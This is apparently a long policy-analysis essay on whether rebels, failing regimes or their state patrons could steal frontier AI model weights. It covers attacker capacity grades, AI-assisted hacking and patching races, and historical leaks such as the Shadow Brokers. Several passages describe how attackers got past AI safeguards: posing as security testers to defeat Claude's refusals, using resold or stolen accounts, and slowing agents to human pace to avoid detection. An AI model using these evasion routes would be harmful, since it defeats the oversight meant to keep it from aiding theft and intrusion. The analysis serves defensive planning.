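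Most of these estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five imaginary experts. The researchers approached 43 human cybersecurity experts, but the nine who accepted assessed only one case, OC3 ransomware against a small business. The simulated experts assessed the other eight, and one human expert checked those answers for implausible values. On the case that both groups assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts may therefore have underestimated AI's effect in the other eight cases.

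The study assumes that attackers can use an AI's full abilities without safeguards, and does not model how defenders might improve. It compares each attacker with and without AI at the same grade, so it cannot show whether AI lets an OC3 team do OC4 work. The closest evidence it offers is that AI increased the number of OC3 gangs attacking small businesses but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. That is mildly reassuring for AI companies, but the models in the study were far weaker than those that solved Zero Energy.

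Because the chances of success at each step multiply, better hacking may not raise the odds of a theft very much. If a theft has four steps, each with a 40 percent chance of success, the overall chance is 2.6 percent. If an agent raises two of the steps to 80 percent and cannot help with the others, the overall chance is about 10 percent. It reaches 41 percent only if the agent helps equally with all four. In a theft of weights, the difficult steps may be to deceive the second employee who has to approve access and to copy the file without setting off an alarm.

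### What agents replace

The table applies the five questions about a group's capacity to a team whose model is as good as GPT-6.2 Astra and has no safeguards. Few teams outside governments and AI companies are likely to have such a model today.

| Part of the operation | What AI supplies | What the group still needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Most of the hands-on hacking and some of the search for new flaws | Someone to direct the agents and check their work; recruiters, spies and people who can enter a building |
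| Time | Hours instead of weeks for moving through a network | Time to copy the file |
| Money | Very cheap labour | Accounts or a large server; money for bribes |
| Infrastructure | Attack programs written or repaired on demand | Servers abroad, hidden connections, often stolen logins |
| State resources | Nothing | Protection from arrest; intercepted communications |

AI helps most by saving time, which losing sides lack most. A regime with an even chance of surviving the next three months has a 25 percent chance of still being in power at the end of a six-month operation. If AI agents cut the operation to one month, the chance rises to 79 percent. An agent on a rented server abroad could also have maintained access to victims' networks during the 18 days in January 2026 when Iran's hackers were idle.

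Even a coup faction with only a week could complete a 15-hour break-in if it had the right model and a way in. It would still have to copy the weights file, and an AI agent cannot speed up a slow connection, though it could look for a faster route out of the building or a less protected copy.

Speed also makes intruders easier to notice. At its busiest in the 2025 campaign, Claude sent several requests a second, a rate that Anthropic called physically impossible for people. Defenders can look for request rates that high. The thief can slow the agent to a human pace, but then loses some of the time AI would have saved.

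Agents could erode the state's advantage in zero-days. An OC3 team can rarely find or afford a large stock, but an agent that finds new flaws for a few hundred dollars each would let it build one, although Irregular's results suggest that the agent would fail on the best-protected products. The state also loses its exclusive hold on a flaw when someone else finds it, and AI makes such discoveries more likely.

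AI does much less to replace spies and police powers. It can find an unhappy employee online or write a convincing first message, but it cannot protect the group's hackers from arrest, threaten an engineer's parents or carry a hard drive out of a locked room. Most of the attack vectors that RAND considers probably infeasible below OC4 depend on spies or police powers, and they remain out of an OC3 team's reach.

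Infrastructure is somewhere in between. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) lists building a robust network of proxies as one way a fully independent hacking agent might avoid discovery. Agents can already help with some infrastructure work. For example, a competent agent would probably have told the hackers behind the GuardZoo spyware to protect their server's logs.

An OC3 team with such a model could probably do most of the hacking that required an OC4 team in 2024, but little of the spying. The Cyber-Partisans would gain more than the Houthis because they have the experience to direct an agent and recognise its mistakes. A failing regime would gain the most if it still had informers, police and a few good hackers, since AI would replace the hacking capacity it had lost.

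Intelligence agencies can use the same agents, so the gap between OC3 and OC4 attackers may not shrink. That does not help an AI company, because a more capable OC3 team is harder to stop even if OC4 teams have improved as much. A company that only just meets RAND's 2024 standard for SL3 may now face OC3 teams that are much better than the ones RAND had in mind.

### Robbing a company with its own model

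The best hacking models belong to the companies that the thief wants to rob. To use GPT-6.2 Astra against OpenAI, a rebel movement would have to send its requests through OpenAI's computers, where the company can read them, refuse them and close the account. Stealing the weights would remove this obstacle, but the movement would need the model's help to steal them.

OpenAI has made it harder to get hacking help from its models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It offers a version with fewer refusals only to approved security users, whom it also monitors, according to Thesis9.

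A model with a 91.5 percent refusal rate still answers about one request in twelve. If every attempt were independent, someone who asked in ten different ways would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. But a long attack needs many answers, and an account that keeps getting refusals looks suspicious.

In 2025, the Chinese group got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. It kept the attack up long enough for Anthropic to detect it, and the company then spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached and closing accounts. By then the hackers had already broken into several organisations. A losing side might likewise accept that its accounts would be closed after it had broken in, especially if it needed the model for only a day or two.

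A regime could also use one company's model to attack another company. If it attacked Anthropic with an OpenAI model, Anthropic would not see the regime's requests to the model, and OpenAI might take some time to understand them. OpenAI could then warn Anthropic, as Anthropic says it warned affected organisations and other companies in 2025.

A thief can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, which runs without an account. A joint British and American assessment from July found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026).

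Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that lag holds, an open model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, should appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could come sooner, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy, or later, because open models may not repeat the closed models' recent jumps. Until then, a group that wants to avoid going through the AI companies has to use a weaker model.

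On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It blamed publicly available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Artex, the framework getting the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

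A reseller can hide the customer's name and country, which is useful to a regime under sanctions. But the AI company still receives the requests, and the reseller may be able to read them too. An account stolen from an approved security tester would be more useful, since it gets fewer refusals and its owner has a reason to ask about hacking. The contractors who reached Claude Mythos Preview had a similar advantage.

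The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that their tools gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. This suggests that cheap AI is so far making ordinary attacks faster and more numerous. The finding is weaker evidence about weight theft, which would need a rarer kind of attack and might not appear in the NCSC's reports.

A losing side can therefore get AI help with hacking without first stealing a frontier model, but only from a weaker model or through an account it may lose. The AI company can defend itself with its newest model, sometimes before anyone outside the company can use it.

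### Patching against the clock

AI also helps defenders find flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC head Richard Horne says major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the world's computing, fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month. Each fix may also make a zero-day that somebody was saving unusable.

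Suppose a regime has 50 zero-days, and defenders find and fix 20 percent of the remaining ones each month. After six months it has about 13 left. If defenders found only 5 percent a month, it would still have about 37. A large stock used to be one of the strongest advantages of an old hacking programme, but because of AI, regimes may have to renew theirs constantly. A regime that stopped looking for new flaws during a crisis would lose its stock faster than it would have a few years ago.

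A fix protects only those who install it, and agents make it easier to attack everyone else. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A frontier AI company can probably do that for its own systems, but it cannot be sure that every small supplier will. Attackers got into both Aeroflot and Anthropic's business systems through suppliers.

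Officials expect attackers to gain more than defenders at first. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason, according to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, is that an attacker can try a new tool at once, while a company has to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate the change across important systems. If an agent breaks something during an attack, the attacker loses an opportunity, but if it breaks something while defending a data centre, millions of customers may lose service.

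This argument applies less to AI companies than to hospitals or water suppliers. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its customers did, and could have used it to search its own networks for weaknesses. Its engineers know how to run agents and have enough computers to run thousands of them. But the companies may not use this lead for security, because they also need those computers and engineers to build the next model.

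The predicted rise in attacks has been slow to appear. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since the summer but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, officials still saw no increase in exploitation to match the number of newly found flaws. The NCSC's report of more AI-assisted attacks came three weeks later. Attackers may have needed a few months to adopt the new tools, or criminals may merely have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

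Many officials think companies have little time left to prepare. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence within months, not years. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, however, describes recent progress as impressive but in line with long-term trends. Companies could therefore have seen it coming, but that doesn't give those that failed to prepare any more time.

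The arrival of free models as good as GPT-6.2 Astra is a more useful deadline for protecting frontier weights than any general forecast. If they arrive in the spring of 2027, any rebel movement with a large server can then use one against OpenAI and Anthropic. That gives the companies a few months to fix the reported shortfalls at SL3, but far too little time to reach full protection at SL5.

Much of what SL3 requires could be ready sooner, and some of it is hard for an agent to defeat. A company can reduce the number of people who may copy the weights, delete spare copies and have a second employee properly check each request. It can also enforce the limit on outgoing data with separate equipment that an intruder on the main network cannot change. With a limit of 1 megabit a second, an agent that reached the weights in 15 hours would still need half a year to send them out.

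## Would a capable foreign intelligence service steal weights for a client?

Rebels and failing governments often have a stronger state behind them. Russia backed Assad, and Iran backs Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. A client could leave the theft to its patron's intelligence service. Several services could probably steal frontier weights, but it is less clear why any of them would share the weights with a client.

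### Which services could steal weights

RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept in 2026, do not name any states. Placing a service on the scale therefore means judging it by its past operations.

China's intelligence services are the strongest of those with an obvious reason to steal from an American AI company. In the late 2000s, hackers whom American officials linked to China copied several terabytes of design data on the F-35 fighter, more than a two-terabyte model contains. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts the cost of the aircraft's intellectual property at more than $50 billion. The hackers reportedly missed the most sensitive files, which were on computers with no internet connection. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a secret Microsoft signing key to read email at the US State and Commerce departments, and Microsoft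 could not establish how they had obtained the key. It was closely guarded, but far smaller than a set of model weights.

China also has a large hacking workforce. *Hand and Glove* (2025), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, describes more than 100 companies that hack under contract for China's Ministry of State Security. In April 2020, a researcher at one contractor, Sichuan Silence, used a previously unknown flaw against 81,000 firewalls. OC4 is a safe rating for China, which probably reaches OC5 in the few operations its leaders care about most.

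Russia's foreign intelligence service ran the SolarWinds operation. In early 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the same service had read Microsoft executives' email and accessed some of the company's source code. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, named China and Russia as the most persistent and active hacking threats to the United States. But SWP reports that the war in Ukraine has strained Russia's hacking units, so they may have fewer people to spare for a client's request.

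The United States and Israel almost certainly reach OC5. Most experts credit them with Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, though neither has admitted it. The worm reached computers that had no internet connection, which RAND's experts gave an OC4 operation little chance of doing. Washington has easier ways to get an American company's model than stealing it. Israel, Britain and France probably have services good enough to steal one, but doing so for a client would risk their most important alliance.

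That leaves China, Russia, North Korea (probably OC4) and Iran (OC3 or a weak OC4) as the likely thieves. Of the four, Iran has the most rebel clients but the least capacity to steal weights for them.

If the reports about OpenAI's and Anthropic's security are right, an OC4 operation could realistically succeed against either company. China and Russia run such operations routinely, so they could spare one to steal weights for a client if they wanted to.

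### Four ways to help a client

A patron could steal the weights and give the client a copy, or keep them and run the model on the client's behalf. It could also give the client a model that wasn't stolen, or help the client attempt the theft.

| What the patron does | Cost | Exposure | Control over the copy | Secrecy of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals the weights and hands them over | A full theft, then a few hard drives | High, because the client's people may talk, defect or be captured | Lost for good | Lasts only as long as the client keeps quiet |
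| Steals the weights and runs the model for the client | A full theft, plus computers and staff | Low | Kept | Probably lasts |
| Supplies its own model or an open-weight one | A server and a few engineers at most | Very low | None over an open-weight model, but little to lose | No theft to hide |
| Gives tools and training | Months of instructors' time, and tools that may stop working once used | Moderate, because investigators may recognise the tools | The client holds any copy | A clumsy attempt may alert the company |

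A patron that has the weights can easily hand them to a client, but doing so lets many more people into the secret. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nevo considered a company that gives 50 employees full access to its weights and can be 98 percent sure of each one. The chance that at least one of them leaks is still almost two-thirds. Similarly, if 20 of a client's officers and engineers can copy the file and each is 98 percent reliable, the chance of a leak is 33 percent. If each is only 90 percent reliable, which may be optimistic for a government near collapse, the chance is 88 percent.

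The client may also lose the war. When Assad's government fell, rebels and reporters were soon reading the files in its intelligence offices. If a patron had given Assad frontier weights, they could have found those too, unless someone had wiped the disks first.

A weak client would also do little to hide the service's involvement. If the Houthis, who look like an OC2 attacker, were found with an American company's best model, few investigators would believe they had stolen it alone. Suspicion would fall on Iran first, and then on any stronger service that might have helped. A more capable client, such as a government with a respectable hacking programme, would hide the service's role better but would also need less help.

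The patron can avoid most of these problems by running the model for the client. The client sends its questions to the patron's computers, so the patron has the same hold over it that an American AI company has over its customers. The patron can also pass the model off as its own. Someone might recognise the model by its answers, as enthusiasts did when Mistral's model leaked, but if only a few dozen officers used the service, outsiders would have little to study.

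The client doesn't need to use the model. Its patron could use a stolen model to hack into an enemy headquarters and give the client only the documents it found there. The National Interest's *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons* describes a similar arrangement in NATO, which at least nine states have joined. A member tells the alliance that it can achieve some effect on an enemy's computers, and then does so without revealing its methods.

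Supplying an open-weight model is the easiest option, and stolen weights would put the client only a few months further ahead. A client short of engineers and electricity would benefit more from a working server and two people to maintain it than from a better model it could not run. China could also offer access to its companies' unreleased models, which might be better than anything the client could download.

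Giving the client tools and training has the advantage that the client would commit the crime itself, but states are reluctant to share their best hacking tools even with allies. The National Interest compares such tools with fighter jets, which a country can sell without weakening its own air force. But a country that shares an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw, may lose the use of it, because once the ally uses it, the victim may discover the flaw and fix it for everyone. States therefore prefer to teach allies how to find flaws themselves, and they do even that only for governments they trust.

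This reluctance would be decisive in a theft of weights. A client would need a stock of zero-days to get through several layers of defence, and a patron willing to give up that many would have better odds if its own hackers used them. A failed attempt by the client would also alert the company, and the patron could then lose any access it already had.

### What Iran has shared

Iran's record with its clients is the closest public precedent. OODA Loop's *Hezbollah Goes on the Cyber Offensive with Iran's Help* (2018) describes Hezbollah hackers learning quickly under Iranian guidance. Two later cases show more clearly what that help involved.

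In 2022 Microsoft found that a Lebanon-based group it called Polonium had been attacking organisations that hackers from Iran's intelligence ministry had already broken into. Microsoft's *Exposing POLONIUM activity and infrastructure targeting Israeli organizations* (2022) suggests that the ministry may have handed its access over to the group. Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the two were coordinating, based on their shared victims, techniques and tools, and it did not observe a handover. If Microsoft was right, Iran gave the group access to particular networks, probably after taking what it wanted from them.

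The second case is a November 2023 cyberattack on Ziv hospital in northern Israel. According to Israel Hayom (2023), Israel's National Cyber Directorate blamed Iran's intelligence ministry and Lebanese Cedar, which it called a Hezbollah unit, and named the unit's leader. This is a firmer attribution than security companies had offered for Lebanese Cedar, though it comes from a government that was fighting Hezbollah at the time. If it is correct, Hezbollah has an experienced hacking team, and the OC3 grade fits.

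The directorate said it stopped the attack before the hackers could disrupt the hospital, but they still stole patients' data. Dark Reading's *Israel Blames Iran for Hospital Data Breach* (2023) reports that they took about 500 gigabytes, a quarter of the size of a two-terabyte model. Iran and Hezbollah apparently worked together on the attack, so Hezbollah's hackers may have learned Iranian methods and shared the stolen data. However, hospitals are much easier targets than AI companies, and the public accounts do not explain which side did what.

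The head of the directorate later claimed that Iranian and Hezbollah groups were cooperating to attack Israel "in every sector" (Crisis Group, 2024). The claim suggests that the partnership was routine, but it is little evidence of how good the shared tools were.

Iran may have shared information with the Houthis rather than hacking skill. On 27 January 2024 Imperial Kitten, a group that probably works for the IRGC, searched for the location of a specific ship. Five days later the Houthis unsuccessfully fired a missile at the same ship. AWS's *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings* treats the connection as unmistakable. The timing is suspicious, but Amazon did not show that anyone passed the location to the Houthis, who could also have tracked the ship in other ways. If Iran did pass it on, the Houthis received one useful fact and did not need the hacking tools used to obtain it.

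Less is known about Hamas. OODA Loop's *Maturing HAMAS Information Operations Gives Iran Another Asset in the Region* says that Iran has given Hamas money, weapons and training, but that outsiders don't know how much of the training covered hacking.

Iran's clients have therefore probably received training, second-hand access to hacked networks, a role in joint operations and occasional intelligence. There is no public case of Iran giving them a stock of zero-days or valuable technology stolen from a Western company. Iran may not have had many zero-days to give, and a quiet transfer might never become public. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a patron that shares what it gets from hacking more readily than its means of hacking.

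Iran has also found a way to get deniability without trusting a client. In 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers broke into American water systems and presented itself as activists. The US Treasury soon sanctioned six IRGC officials for directing the operation, as CSIS's *Beyond Hacktivism* recounts. A state that wants someone else to take the blame for stealing weights can invent a group in the same way, which avoids the risk that a real client will defect or ask for a copy.

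### What states give criminals

States also work with criminal hackers, who differ from other clients because they often have skills the state wants. Russia mainly gives them protection. In 2009, officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, warned the credit-card thief Roman Seleznev of his planned arrest, and he stayed free until he was arrested on holiday in the Maldives in 2014.

That year the FSB recruited Aleksey Belan, a hacker already on the FBI's most-wanted list, to break into Yahoo. He obtained credentials for at least 500 million email accounts, according to SWP. The FSB got the accounts it wanted, but American prosecutors alleged that Belan also used his access for his own gain, searching people's email for gift cards and credit card numbers.

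China has had similar trouble with contractors. When defenders began to fix the hacked firewalls in 2020, the Sichuan Silence researcher released ransomware to cover up the intrusions. The US Treasury later said the ransomware could have made an energy company's oil rigs malfunction and put workers' lives at risk. A partner with a copy of frontier weights might be just as hard to restrain, and the patron could not take the copy back.

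In partnerships between states and criminals, hacking tools mostly pass from the criminals to the state. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Russian military hackers buy cheap criminal tools partly because they lose little if someone discovers the tools. An agency that saves its best tools for its most important work will probably also keep a stolen frontier model for itself and give clients something less valuable.

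### When would a patron hand over a copy?

Some patrons might still give a client stolen weights. Once the weights are stolen, making another copy takes almost no effort, and unlike an exploit, a model doesn't become less effective when others use it. Keeping the copy secret also matters less over time. A patron that has held a model for five months and expects a free one to match it in the sixth may see little harm in giving it away, though by then the client would gain little from it too.

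A patron under attack might be more willing to supply a client with stolen weights, because it may stop caring about sanctions or the secrecy of its methods. If Iran had held frontier weights in March 2026, it might have sent copies to Hezbollah and the Houthis so that someone could keep using them. But it would probably have needed to steal them before the war.

North Korea is a more plausible supplier. It is good at stealing, always needs foreign currency, and is already under so many sanctions that more would make little difference. But it would want payment, and a rival AI developer could pay more than a militia.

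A patron might also want to cause harm for its own sake. A hostile state could decide that the best use of American weights was to get them to as many of America's enemies as possible, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. If several states and criminal gangs could have carried out the theft, investigators might never prove which one did. But publishing the weights anonymously would serve this purpose better than giving them to a client, because it would reach more people and there would be no client who could reveal the source.

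The case against handing over a copy is stronger, mainly because hidden access to an AI company is worth more than any one model. A service that remains undetected can return to steal later models. If it kept its access for as long as the SolarWinds hackers did, it could copy several generations of models at the 2026 pace of releases. If a careless client exposed the theft, the company would search its network, and the service could lose that access.

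The weights are also worth more to a strong patron than to a weak client. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods their makers used to create or improve them. Chinese AI companies could study a stolen model to improve their own, whereas Assad's intelligence service could only have run it. Beijing would therefore have good reason to keep the weights to itself.

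Stealing weights for a client would also risk American retaliation. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cooperate only selectively even with each other, partly, according to Gabbard, because they fear a direct confrontation with the United States. Giving a Houthi hacking unit the best American model would be a serious provocation, and a downloaded Chinese model would serve the Houthis almost as well.

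Patrons are therefore most likely to help with open-weight models, and perhaps with a stolen model that they keep on their own computers. A patron is unlikely to hand over stolen weights deliberately, because it would have to be capable enough to steal them and reckless enough not to mind losing control of them. North Korea may be the only state that comes close to being both.

### Copies that escape

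The client could get the weights without its patron's consent if a dishonest officer sold them or someone published them. State hackers have sold stolen data before. In 2020 the United States charged two Iranians with hacking partly for their government and, in other cases, selling the data for their own profit. In August 2024 the FBI and other American agencies reported that an Iran-based group was helping ransomware gangs break into networks for a share of the proceeds, probably without Tehran's approval. Google Threat Intelligence Group could not independently confirm the report but found older signs of the same group offering access for sale.

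Even rich and careful agencies lose secrets. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave a large collection of the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it in March 2017. In February 2024 someone posted online hundreds of internal files from I-Soon, one of China's hacking contractors. If Chinese intelligence let several contractors work with stolen weights, the weights could leak from any of them.

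The Shadow Brokers, a group whose members nobody has publicly identified, carried out the most damaging leak of this kind. In August 2016 it posted a set of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency and offered to auction more for bitcoin. Few people bid. The group tried other ways to sell the tools over the following months, also with little success, and on 14 April 2017 it published a large batch for free.

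The batch included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows that let an attacker take over a computer over a network. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May, four weeks after the leak, hackers released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

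North Korea got the NSA hacking tool it used in WannaCry from the internet and had it working within a month, without having to breach the NSA or ask anyone for help. Many suspect that Russian intelligence was behind the Shadow Brokers, who leaked the tool. If so, the leak is a precedent for a state spreading stolen capabilities to cause harm. It also shows the risk of doing so, because WannaCry infected about 1,000 computers at Russia's own interior ministry.

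### How far weights resemble the NSA's tools

A leaked frontier model would be as impossible to recall as the NSA's leaked tools, as Meta found with LLaMA. Its size would slow the spread only a little. The NSA's tools took minutes to download and a frontier model might take a day or two, but people already download free models nearly as large.

Getting enough computing power is a bigger obstacle. Anyone with a laptop could run EternalBlue, but a small rebel group might be unable to run a frontier model. Criminals would probably run the leaked model on hired or hacked machines and sell such groups access, though these customers would lose some of the independence that makes a stolen copy attractive.

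Model weights are harder to lose by accident than hacking tools. A hacking tool has to run on the victim's computer or send data to it, where defenders can capture and copy it. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group was using versions of NSA tools in 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published them, and thought the group might have reconstructed them from an American attack. Nobody can recover a model's weights this way, because they stay on the attacker's server and only the attack that the model designed reaches the victim. Weights can still leak through theft, a sale or a careless copy.

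Stolen weights would probably be easier to sell than the hacking tools the Shadow Brokers offered. The Shadow Brokers struggled partly because buyers could not be sure what was in an encrypted file from anonymous thieves, whereas someone selling a frontier model could let buyers test it before paying. A rival developer would probably buy first, but the price should fall as copies multiply and the model ages. A losing side might eventually be able to afford a copy, but by then a free model might be just as good.

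Leaks tend to come too late to preserve a lead of a few months. The newest files in the Shadow Brokers' first release dated from 2013, about three years earlier. Frontier weights that leaked after three years would be far behind the free models of the day. Suppose that a copy held by a foreign service has a 10 percent chance of leaking each year (an invented figure) and that free models take six months to match it. The chance that it leaks while still ahead is about 5 percent. If three states steal the same model and each holds a copy, the chance that at least one copy leaks in time rises to about 15 percent.

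A timely leak of the weights would help every regime and rebel movement with a server, along with their enemies. It would give a particular client less of an advantage than receiving the weights secretly from its patron, but it could do more harm overall.

Old weights also remain usable longer than old exploits, because no company can send out an update that disables a stolen model. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it hardly matters that a better one comes out a few months later. This argument is most convincing for dangers such as biological weapons, where defences improve slowly. It is weaker for hacking. A model stolen in 2026 would still find the same kinds of flaws in 2028, but developers would have spent two years using newer models to help repair the software it targets.
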